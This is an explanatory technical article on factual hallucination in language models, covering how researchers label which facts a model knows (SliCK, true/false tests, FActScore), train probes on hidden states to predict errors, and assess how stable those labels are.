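# Probing language models for knowledge areas prone to hallucination

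## Factual hallucination, stored knowledge and probes

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When it answers a question without documents or a search engine, it relies on stored knowledge, meaning facts it can produce from its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Sometimes it produces a factual hallucination, which is a plausible but false statement about the world presented as fact. These errors are more common in areas where the model has little stored knowledge. Researchers look for such areas by training small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity, and they can use the probes' predictions to map them.

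In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) separates factuality errors from faithfulness errors. Crediting Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone is a factuality error, because it contradicts real-world facts. A model makes a faithfulness error when it is given a passage placing the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region and its summary says "the mountain ranges of central Africa" instead. This mistake reveals little about the model's stored knowledge, since the passage contained the right answer. From here on, "factual hallucination" excludes errors of this second kind.

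In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token throughout an enormous body of text. A token is a word or a piece of one (DEEPSEEK may be split into D, EEP, SEE and K). The model acquires most of its world knowledge at this stage. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, often instructions paired with good responses, and usually teaches the model a task or a style.

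### Ignorance, abstention and hallucination

Saying that a model knows a fact means only that it can produce the right answer from its weights. A model that can't do this is ignorant of the fact, but it hallucinates only if it gives an answer anyway instead of declining or saying that it does not know.

The gap between the two can be large. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a knowledge graph (a database of entities and their relations), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave descriptions that matched the entity they were asked about 38.80% of the time. But Llama hallucinated on 30.00% of the questions and Gemma on 58.67%. Almost all of the difference is due to abstention. Subtracting both rates from 100% leaves about 31% of questions unanswered for Llama and under 3% for Gemma.

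Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) made an even cleaner comparison by holding the model fixed. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, they ran each of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first with the question alone and then with an instruction that abstaining would earn nothing.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
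|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, no credit for abstaining | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The last two rows come from the same weights, but one added instruction raised the share of wrong answers from a fifth to over three quarters without changing the facts stored in the model. With that instruction, GPT-5-mini answered about another 62% of the questions but gained only about six points of accuracy, so most of its earlier abstentions were well placed. A map of this model's hallucinations would therefore depend on the prompt, even though a map of the gaps in its stored knowledge would stay much the same.

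*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on made-up terms and entities, which they cannot have stored knowledge of. Hallucination rates across six models ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Models hallucinated more often when asked what a nonexistent concept means (33.4%) than when asked whether it exists (16.2%). The cautious models also tended to abstain more on real concepts, so a low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence that a model can tell what it knows from what it does not.

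Models can also give wrong answers when they have the correct ones stored. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) collected questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts under a neutral prompt, and then changed the prompt. The model now answered 4% to 24% of these questions wrong, depending on the model, dataset and prompt. Even a prompt that wasn't hostile could cause errors. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when instructed to give factual and precise answers.

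A map of what a model doesn't know therefore includes areas where a careful model would abstain rather than hallucinate, and it omits some errors on facts the model has stored. To show where the model is likely to hallucinate, the map also needs an estimate of how readily the model answers when it should not, measured on the kind of prompts users will write.

Current models show the same split. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall from October 2026, covers business, law, health, software engineering and other fields. Claude Fable 5.1, at its maximum setting, had the highest accuracy, with 68% of answers correct. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, was 46, which implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. Its hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis defines as wrong answers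 divided by all responses that were not correct, was 11%. Together these two figures imply that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly, fewer than Fable, but only about 5% incorrectly. These rates come from deliberately hard questions (the current version dropped those that had become too easy) and don't represent error rates in everyday use.

The benchmark defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. In the same test run, Fable gave wrong answers to 22% of all questions and failed to answer 32% correctly, so its hallucination rate is around 69%.

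### Why knowledge is uneven

Language models are more likely to recall facts that appear more often in their pretraining text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, using two large question sets. For each question, they counted the pretraining documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet Dante was born. They then compared these counts with the models' answers. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents to above 55% on those with about ten thousand.

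Questions about rare facts do not seem inherently harder, since human annotators who could read the background text were most accurate on the questions with few relevant documents. To test whether the number of relevant documents affects a model's accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, removed every relevant document for a sample of questions (about 30% of the corpus in all), and trained it again. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few, because the first model already failed them. *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a later study of different models, also reports more hallucination on knowledge that is less frequent in pretraining.

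Counts of relevant training documents are an inadequate map of what a model knows. They are noisy: in a hand check of 300 documents, only 33% held enough information to answer the question, and another 27% held something relevant. Counting also takes a lot of computation, and most developers of leading models do not publish their training text. Nor do counts account for differences between models trained on the same text. BLOOM-176B was more than four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model on questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, though both had trained on the same corpus. The models in these experiments are old, and newer ones surely recall more of the rare facts, but their recall is still likely to depend on how often a fact appears in the training text. There is also a theoretical reason to expect this.

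### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues link the error rate after pretraining to the share of facts that the training data contain exactly once. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, for which no pattern helps: nothing about a person's name reveals the birthday. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and the singleton rate s is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by N. The smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question is m, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, as when it rains on about 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance. The theorem requires only a weak form of calibration, so δ covers only the responses to which the model assigns a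 probability above 1/m. It is the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of the training distribution.

The reasoning starts with a person whose birthday does not appear in the training text. Text about people states birthdays confidently, and a calibrated model reproduces that habit, so it gives a date. It has no basis for choosing among 365 dates and will nearly always be wrong. The error rate is therefore close to the probability that a question concerns a fact absent from training, which statisticians call the missing mass. Absent facts can't be counted, so the missing mass has to be estimated. In the estimator developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the fraction of a sample made up of items seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new.

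If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, as Kalai and colleagues suppose, the rule of thumb gives an error rate of at least 20% on birthdays. The full formula gives a lower bound of 18.9% with a billion training examples and perfect calibration, because its two middle terms each subtract about half a percentage point. With a million examples, the bound falls to 7.7%, which is still true but much less informative.

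The other conditions are that the training data contain no falsehoods, each fact has a single wording, and questions arrive with the same frequencies as in training. Real data break all of these, and Kalai and colleagues expect such departures to raise the error rate. Calibration is the condition whose failure can lower the error rate. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities. Fine-tuning and later stages do not have this effect. The bound does not constrain a model that has learned to abstain on unfamiliar birthdays, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the work, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

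The more serious limitation for mapping where a model hallucinates is that the theorem predicts an error rate but doesn't identify which facts the model will get wrong. The facts seen once in training are used only to estimate how many were never seen. A model could recall every fact it saw once and still have the predicted error rate, because all its mistakes could be about facts missing from the training data.

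Models can also fail to recall facts that are repeated in their training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which gave an earlier version of the result, found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucination on facts that appear more than once, such as references to books and articles. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest in the 2026 paper that the cause may be how the network represents such facts, since it stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, even perfect counts of how often facts appear in the training data would miss some weak areas, and finding those would require examining the model itself.

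### Hidden states and probes

A language model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then computes a new vector for every token, using the previous vectors for that token and the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The hidden states at the last token of a question may indicate whether the model will answer correctly, before it starts writing the answer.

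A probe tries to read those signs. The basic version is logistic regression on a hidden state h:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here p is the predicted probability that the model's answer will be wrong. The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries. The number b is a constant added to this sum, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number x to a value between 0 and 1. For example, if a toy hidden state has two entries, h = (2, −1), and the probe has weights w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.3, then w·h + b = 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8. Sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the probe predicts about a 69% chance of error.

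Training the probe requires a set of questions for which researchers already know whether the model answered correctly. An algorithm adjusts w and b so that p is high for wrong answers and low for right ones. The language model itself doesn't change during this training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, compared with the model's eight billion.

Simhi and colleagues trained similar linear classifiers on three models. The classifiers distinguished errors caused by missing knowledge, errors made despite stored knowledge, and correct answers with accuracy well above chance. They also found that different models hallucinate on different questions, so a probe's labels should come from the model whose hidden states it reads.

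The usual metric for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Suppose two wrong answers receive scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers receive 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one correct answer (the exception is 0.4 and 0.6), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

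AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Halving all five scores in the example leaves it at 0.83 but also halves the predicted error rate. This doesn't matter if the scores are only used to flag the riskiest answers, but a map that averages them to estimate how often a model fails on a topic needs accurate probabilities.

Researchers first ask the model each question many times and label the fact by how often the answer is right, commonly in four categories from reliably known to unknown. They then train a probe to predict errors from the model's hidden states, and combine its predictions by entity and topic into a knowledge map. Next they check the map on questions the probe has not seen, and test whether its scores reflect the model's knowledge or something easier to detect, such as how famous the subject is. After these checks, they use the map to prepare training data by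 choosing which facts to strengthen, leave out or mark as unknown before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning on examples the model does not already know can increase hallucination.

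## Labelling which facts a model knows

A probe learns to reproduce the labels in its training data, including their errors. If researchers ask a model each question once and label the fact as known when the answer is right, chance decides the label for a fact the model recalls half the time, and a correct guess counts as knowledge. A probe trained on these labels predicts whether the model will answer correctly under that one prompt, which is not quite the same as whether it has stored the fact. Researchers have no direct record of what a model knows to check the labels against, so the labelling procedure they choose determines what "known" means.

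### SliCK

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). They wanted to learn how fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts affects a model, so they first had to establish which facts were unfamiliar to it.

Their questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset made from triplets in Wikidata, a public knowledge base. Each relation has a question template, which turns (Paris, location, France) into "Where is Paris located?" They dropped questions with more than one right answer. They used the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S, which had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

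A base model continues text, so every prompt starts with four answered examples of the same relation to show what an answer looks like. A prompt about the occupation of the geneticist Ron Konopka first gives the occupations of four other people, including the film director Nicolas Roeg. The choice of examples can change the answer, so SliCK uses ten prompts per question, each with a different random set of four examples.

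The model answers each of these ten prompts 17 times. One answer is greedy, meaning the model picks the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same greedy answer. The other 16 are sampled randomly at a temperature of 0.5, so the model occasionally picks a less probable token. Each fact therefore gets 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches Wikidata's.

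| Category | Correct greedy answers (of 10) | Correct sampled answers (of 160) | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 10 | any number | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | 1 to 9 | any number | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | 0 | 1 or more | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
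| Unknown | 0 | 0 | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues report these shares for EntityQuestions. Their counts for the 12 relations in the training data come to 24%, 25%, 17% and 34%.

A fact is WeaklyKnown if, for example, none of its 10 greedy answers and 3 of its 160 sampled answers (about 1.9%) are correct. A single correct greedy answer would have made it MaybeKnown, regardless of the samples. Greedy answers take priority because a model that knows a fact should produce it consistently. Oddly, this ranks a fact with one correct greedy answer and five correct samples above a fact with no correct greedy answers and seventy correct samples.

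The categories predict later accuracy. After brief fine-tuning on other facts, the models correctly answered at least 95% of HighlyKnown test questions, 53% to 70% of MaybeKnown, 7% to 14% of WeaklyKnown and under 2% of Unknown, depending on the fine-tuning examples.

### Facts in the wrong category

Some facts labelled Unknown are ones the model can answer correctly, but rarely does. If a model gives the right answer in 1% of samples, the chance that 160 independent samples are all wrong, and the fact is labelled Unknown, is 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 20%.

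The true figure is probably higher, because the 160 samples share only ten prompts. If one set of examples in ten raises the chance of recall to 10% and the others reduce it to zero, the average is still 1%, but the chance of missing the fact rises to about 43%. Adding prompts therefore helps more than drawing more samples from each. Gekhman and colleagues saw this in practice. When they used fewer than ten prompts to label questions, the fine-tuned model answered more of the supposedly Unknown ones correctly.

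Guessing has the opposite effect and can make unknown facts look known. A model that knows nothing about a village may still name the right country in 2% of samples because it names that country often. At that rate, it has a 96% chance of at least one correct answer in 160 samples, which is enough to label the fact WeaklyKnown. For the question "Which country is [E] located in?", only 5% of facts were Unknown and 56% were HighlyKnown. For "Where was [E] educated?", 54% were Unknown and 3% were HighlyKnown. Models surely know more about countries than about schools, but there are also far fewer countries to choose from, and a place name often hints at the right one. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by keeping only four relations (spouse, author, manufacturer and record label) whose answers are hard to guess and have one definite form.

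Exact matching also marks some correct answers as wrong. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues read 100 answers that had failed to match and found that 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the right answer and 4 were right at a different level of detail. *Inside-Out* used instruction-tuned models without solved examples to fix the format, and exact matching identified only 19% to 40% of their correct answers, depending on the relation. The two results are compatible because wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones in these samples, so nearly every answer that fails to match can be wrong even if most right answers also fail to match.

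Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues replaced exact matching with a language model judge, Qwen2.5 14B, which follows a short list of steps to compare each answer with Wikidata's. They checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand and found that it rejected almost no correct answers, and that between 91% and 100% of the answers it accepted were correct.

SliCK may label a fact Unknown only because the model words the answer differently from Wikidata, and it is hard to say how often this happens. Two features of the method should make it less common: a fact is labelled Unknown only if all 170 answers fail to match, and the solved examples show the model Wikidata's style. The model's low accuracy on Unknown questions after fine-tuning is some evidence that the labels are right, but that test also used exact matching and would have missed the same paraphrases.

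Correctness labels also don't record how confidently the model answered. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticises the usual evaluations for treating a confident error and a suitably hesitant one alike. This hardly matters for mapping stored knowledge, but it does matter for mapping hallucinations, because a user can discount an answer that comes with a warning.

### True/false questions

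SliCK requires 170 answers per fact, which came to more than 15 million for the full dataset. Stating a fact and asking the model whether it is true requires only one short answer. *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* (2024) uses this method, turning each triplet into a sentence such as "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" and asking whether it is true or false. The true-or-false format also avoids the need to recognize paraphrases of the correct answer.

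A model could get a perfect score on true statements by always answering "true", so the benchmark also includes false statements generated from the same knowledge graph.

Survey researchers call people's tendency to agree with any assertion acquiescence bias. The evidence on language models is less clear. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an earlier test added phrases such as "don't you agree" to its questions, so it is unclear whether a "yes" signals agreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean heavily towards "yes" and others towards "no", and that this persists in current models, including reasoning models.

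The effect of the bias varies with the model and the statements. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) reports that most models verified true statements accurately but did noticeably worse on false ones. The gap can be small on simple, common facts. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), GPT-4 and GPT-4o correctly judged 100% of the true statements and over 93% of the false ones. But the facts that matter for mapping weak areas are obscure, and a model with little information about a fact may be more likely to give its habitual answer.

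A model that says "true" to 90% of statements, whatever their content, is right about 90% of true statements and 10% of false ones. Its average accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing, but a researcher who tested only true statements would label 90% of the facts as known. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* scores each model by the lower of the two accuracies, which would be 10% here, because a model can have a reasonable average even if it misjudges nearly all the true statements or nearly all the false ones.

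That fix works for a whole benchmark. Labelling individual facts requires a stricter test, such as pairing each true statement with a false version and counting the fact as known only if the model judges both correctly. The model that says "true" 90% of the time would pass on 9% of facts. A model that tosses a coin would pass on 25%, which is still a lot of facts wrongly labelled as known. With three false versions per fact, the coin-tosser's pass rate drops to about 6%.

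Forcing a choice between "true" and "false" also assigns labels to statements the model has no knowledge about. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds the label "neither". A statement is true for a model if its probability given the model's knowledge is above a threshold, false if the probability of its negation is above a threshold, and neither if both fall short. If both thresholds are 0.8, a statement with a probability of 0.6 is labelled "neither", although a forced choice would label it "true".

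Even unbiased true/false labels would measure whether a model recognises a correct answer, whereas hallucination happens when it has to produce one. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues compared SliCK with P(True), the probability a model assigns to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. They labelled a fact as unknown if P(True) for the Wikidata answer fell below a threshold. When both methods labelled the same share of facts as unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered far more questions from P(True)'s unknown group than from SliCK's. This preliminary comparison on one model suggests that labels based on the answers a model writes better predict which questions it will fail.

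### Claims in long answers

Users often ask for a paragraph, and a paragraph can be right about a person's birthplace and wrong about the job. *FActScore* (2023) deals with this by splitting a long answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checking each of them against a knowledge source. The score of an answer y is

f(y) = number of supported atomic facts / number of atomic facts

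and a model's score is the average over the prompts to which it responds. A biography with 20 atomic facts, 15 of them supported, scores 0.75.

If the model wrote only five of those statements, all of them supported, it would score 1. *FActScore* measures precision and ignores recall, so a model can raise its score by writing less or by declining difficult prompts. The individual verdicts are still useful as training labels for a probe, since each one marks a particular claim in the model's text as supported or not. But a fact that the model left out gets no label, whether the model knew it or not, so the labels will lean towards facts that the model tends to mention.

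*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the method: whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, all claims matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. The second is the hardest to accept, because it counts a wrong middle name as heavily as a wrong cause of death. Labels also depend on how complete the source is. It may omit a true fact about an obscure person, and a model that states that fact is then marked wrong, even though obscure subjects are where researchers most want to measure what models know.

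### How far labelling methods agree

If stored knowledge is a property of the model, a typo in the question shouldn't change its label. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, tested whether this holds for six methods of sorting questions into those a model knows and those it doesn't:

- the probability of the answer the model gives
- a confidence score that the model states
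- a classifier trained on the model's hidden states
- a follow-up question asking whether the answer was correct
- a follow-up question asking whether the model needs more information
- an added option, "none of the above", which signals a gap if the model picks it

The researchers tested six models with between one and 70 billion parameters on 1,000 test questions from each of two multiple-choice datasets. MMLU contains academic questions, and HellaSwag contains everyday scenes for which the model must choose the most sensible continuation. The researchers then changed the prompts in ways that should not affect what a model knows: they inserted spaces, added typos, shuffled the answer options or put a simple solved example before the question.

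Zhao and colleagues report that shuffling the options can reduce agreement to around 40%. That number is easy to misread. To get it, they took the questions that a method marked as known before and after shuffling, and divided the number in both sets by the number in either. They did the same for the questions marked as unknown, and then took the harmonic mean of the two overlaps, which stays low if either of them is low. For answer probability with Mistral-7B on MMLU, the overlap was 0.72 for known questions and 0.28 for unknown ones:

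2 × 0.72 × 0.28 / (0.72 + 0.28) ≈ 0.40

The method gave 75% of the questions the same label both times, but of the questions it marked unknown at least once, only 28% were marked unknown both times. Together these figures imply that, out of 1,000 questions, it marked about 650 as known both times and about 100 as unknown both times, and changed its label on 250. The 28% figure matters more for a map of weak areas, because the map is made from the questions marked unknown.

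Zhao and colleagues report results in most detail for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Across these models and all methods, the combined overlap on MMLU after shuffling ranged from 0.27 to 0.79. The classifier on hidden states reached 0.60 with Mistral, 0.66 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.36 with OLMo-2-7B. It was the most stable method, or close to it, on the first two models but among the least stable on OLMo, so using hidden states does not by itself keep labels from changing with the wording of the prompt. Larger models did not reliably make labels more stable either.

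Overall accuracy scores can hide this inconsistency. Zhao and colleagues measured how well the follow-up question about correctness identified gaps in Mistral's knowledge, and it scored 0.50 with both the original and the altered prompts. Yet the combined overlap was 0.46 when the options were shuffled, so the method was about as accurate as before on a substantially different set of questions.

The most quoted figure, 7%, comes from a simpler measure, the share of questions on which two methods give the same verdict for the same model and prompt. For Mistral, the stated-confidence and "none of the above" methods agreed on 7% of HellaSwag questions and 54% of MMLU questions.

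An agreement of 7% is far below the 50% expected if both methods labelled questions by coin toss. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low agreement between methods to large differences in the share of questions marked as unknown. Here one method probably marked nearly every question as known and the other nearly every question as unknown, and the likely cause is the choice of cut-off. Methods based on confidence label a question by comparing a score with a cut-off chosen on a separate set of questions. Zhao and colleagues found that the selection procedure picked values as high as 0.98, which rejects almost every answer, and as low as 0.01, which accepts almost every one. When they replaced unreasonable cut-offs with 0.5 in a test on HellaSwag, the combined overlap for stated confidence after shuffling rose from 0.05 to 0.48.

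The 7% is less damning than it first appears, because two methods can rank questions in a similar order and still disagree on nearly all of them if their thresholds differ. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure whether the rankings agreed. Their results also come only from multiple-choice questions, whose options can be shuffled. SliCK, which wasn't among the six methods, uses open questions and pools its answers over ten prompts, which should make its labels more stable. A sensible precaution is to label a sample of facts twice, with fresh prompts, and check how many change category before training on them.

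### Right answers that a model does not produce

SliCK treats a fact as missing if the right answer never appears. *Inside-Out* tested whether that inference is safe. Its measure of knowledge compares answers to a single question. Pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one, score both with some function of the model, and compute

K = number of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / number of pairs

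K works like an AUROC within one question, and it is 1 if the scoring function ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. An external scoring function uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal one can also use its hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal function gives a clearly higher K than any external one.

Gekhman and colleagues tried this on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B with about 1,700 questions. For each question they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers, and had the judge label them. On 64% of questions the model never produced the Wikidata answer, so they added it. The external scores were the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state for the question and answer together.

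An example from Gemma shows how the scores can differ. The question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The candidates included two correct answers (Volvo Buses and Volvo) and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Answer probability put BMW far ahead and ranked only three of the eight pairs correctly. P(True) ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly. Wikidata's answer, "Volvo Buses", did not appear once in 1,000 samples, though "Volvo" did, so exact matching would have labelled this fact Unknown.

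The probe gave a higher average K than every external score for all three models and all four relations. The gap over the best external score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

A more worrying result for anyone who labels facts by sampling is that, on 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the Wikidata answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced that answer. The figure falls to 7.2% if we count only the questions where no correct answer appeared in any wording and the model gave Wikidata's answer a probability below 1%. All 1,000 samples were wrong on 56% of questions, so labelling those questions "unknown" would have been wrong for roughly one in eight of them.

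The probe probably didn't often put the right answer first by luck, since the counts for the spouse questions imply that each had over 200 different candidate answers on average. But it may partly be recognising well-formed answers. Its correct training examples were greedy answers, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which tends to produce odder text. The finding is also limited to 2024 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, because the procedure required too much compute for larger ones.

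Gekhman and colleagues trained this probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly in its greedy answer, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled for the same question. The more obvious method is to collect a model's own answers and label them right or wrong. Most right answers would then come from questions the model knows, and most wrong answers from questions it does not, so the probe might learn to recognize known questions without learning to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Such a probe could still map the model's knowledge, but it would be useless for ranking answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues did not test whether the more obvious method would have failed in this way.

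Hidden facts need different training from missing ones. Using the probe to select among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7% on average. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the Wikidata answer had always been among the candidates. Better selection can't close that gap, because it can't recover an answer that was never sampled. Training would have to make the model more likely to produce the answer, perhaps by using the question in several forms, and this may take less training than teaching a new fact. *Inside-Out* includes no such training, so both suggestions are guesses. It seems safer to say that "I don't know" is a poor training target for these facts, since it would teach the model to respond as if it lacked a fact it has stored.

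### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

A model can also give a wrong answer about a fact it normally gets right. Simhi and colleagues, who provoked such errors by changing the prompt, labelled knowledge with a smaller method similar to SliCK. They had the model answer each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5, with three solved examples before each attempt. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as missing if none were, and set aside the rest.

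With only six attempts, a model that has a 5% chance of recalling a fact will miss it every time in 74% of cases, so the missing group must contain many facts that SliCK would call WeaklyKnown. A fact that the model gets right in 90% of attempts will pass all six more than half the time. Some of the supposed errors despite knowledge may therefore involve facts that the model never recalled fully reliably, which SliCK would call MaybeKnown because the greedy answer depends on the examples in the prompt.

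Simhi and colleagues then asked the known questions again under four kinds of prompt. One requested factual and precise answers. Another put the request in the voice of an invented persona. A third described a student, Bob, who only needs to pass a hard test, and included a few typos. The harshest began with three wrongly answered questions, such as one giving helium as the element with the symbol H. On the quiz dataset TriviaQA, Gemma-2-9B got about 4% of the known questions wrong under each milder prompt and 16% under the harshest. On Natural Questions, a dataset of people's real queries, the figures were 8% to 9% and 24%, respectively.

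The errors were also hard to predict from one model or prompt to another. On TriviaQA, the sets of questions that any two models knew had an overlap of about 0.8 (the number in both sets divided by the number in either). For errors on questions both models knew, the overlap was only 0.1 to 0.36 across the two datasets. A label for an error despite knowledge therefore describes one model under one prompt, and researchers can't reuse it as they might a label for a missing fact.

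To see whether the two kinds of error need different remedies, Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual and precise regardless of any issues in the text. It corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known facts, but only 1% to 3% of the errors on missing ones. Part of this contrast follows from how they chose the questions. A model had failed the questions on known facts under a single prompt, so almost any rewording gives it another chance, whereas it had already failed the questions on missing facts six times. The two groups still differ in practice, because rewording the prompt can help only if the model has the fact to recall.

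When a model lacks a fact, a developer can add it through further training, let the model look it up, or teach the model to abstain. None of these options suits a fact that the model usually gets right. Training on more text about Greenland would do little for a model that already names the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under a neutral prompt. It would make more sense to train the model on the same question under many prompts, including some with mistakes, until its answer stops changing. Teaching the model to abstain on such questions could do harm, because it would withhold answers that are usually correct.

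## Predicting errors from hidden states, question by question

Labelling a fact with SliCK takes 170 answers from the model and a reference answer to check them against. A probe needs sampled answers and references only for its training questions. It can then estimate the chance of an error on a new question from one pass through the model, without a reference answer. This makes it practical to score the very large number of questions that a knowledge map requires.

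### Training the probe

1. Collect questions with reference answers, on the same topics that the map will cover.
2. Have the model answer each question, once or several times, without documents or search.
3. Check the answers against the references and turn the verdicts into a target for each question, such as 0 for right and 1 for wrong.
4. Run each question through the model and store the hidden state at a chosen layer and token.
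5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the target from the stored hidden state, using most of the questions.
6. Choose the layer and other settings on a second set of questions, and measure AUROC on a third set that played no part in training or in these choices.

All paraphrases of a question have to go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the probe can do well on the test by recognising questions it was trained on.

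Step 2 takes nearly all the compute. If a map covers a million questions, sampling ten answers to each means generating ten million answers. Training a probe on 10,000 questions with ten answers each requires generating only 100,000, and then the model just has to read the million questions.

### The end of the question or the end of the answer

A hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the hidden state at the last token of the question is the same whatever the model goes on to write. The hidden state at the last token of a finished answer also depends on the answer.

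In *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) compared these positions in three Llama 2 models. They gave a model a question, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, followed by either a correct answer (nothing) or a false one (you grow watermelons in your stomach). They then measured how far each answer moved the last layer's hidden state from its value at the end of the question. On average, correct answers moved it further. The answers came from a dataset, not from the models, but the result suggests that a probe at the end of an answer can use information about that particular answer.

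A probe for catching errors in a conversation can sensibly use the hidden states of the answer. A map of error-prone areas needs an estimate of how often the model fails on each question, whichever answer it gives. If the model is right half the time, its end-of-answer hidden states will vary from sample to sample, so the researcher would have to generate several answers and average their scores. That requires the computation the probe was supposed to save. Using the hidden state at the last token of the question gives one score per question without generating anything. It is usually somewhat less accurate, because whether an answer is right depends partly on what happens while the model is writing it.

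### A single right-or-wrong label

In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an early probe of this kind on Llama-2-7B. They used 15 task types, including question answering, translation and summarisation, drawn from over 700 datasets. They compared each response with a reference using three automatic metrics. A response counted as faithful if it agreed logically with the reference and scored above the median on the other two metrics, and as hallucinated if it failed all three tests. Responses with mixed results fit neither definition, so the probe was probably tested mostly on clear cases, which would inflate its scores.

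The probe was a small neural network that read the last token of the prompt. It predicted correctly 84.32% of the time on average, and 82.55% on question answering. Asking the model whether it could answer accurately worked much less well, because the model nearly always said yes. Another baseline used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the prompt's wording is to the model. Its accuracy ranged from 50% on translation to 92% on turning data into text.

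The probe took 0.05 seconds per prompt. Generating a response of up to 50 tokens took 3.37 seconds, so sampling ten responses one after another would take about 34 seconds.

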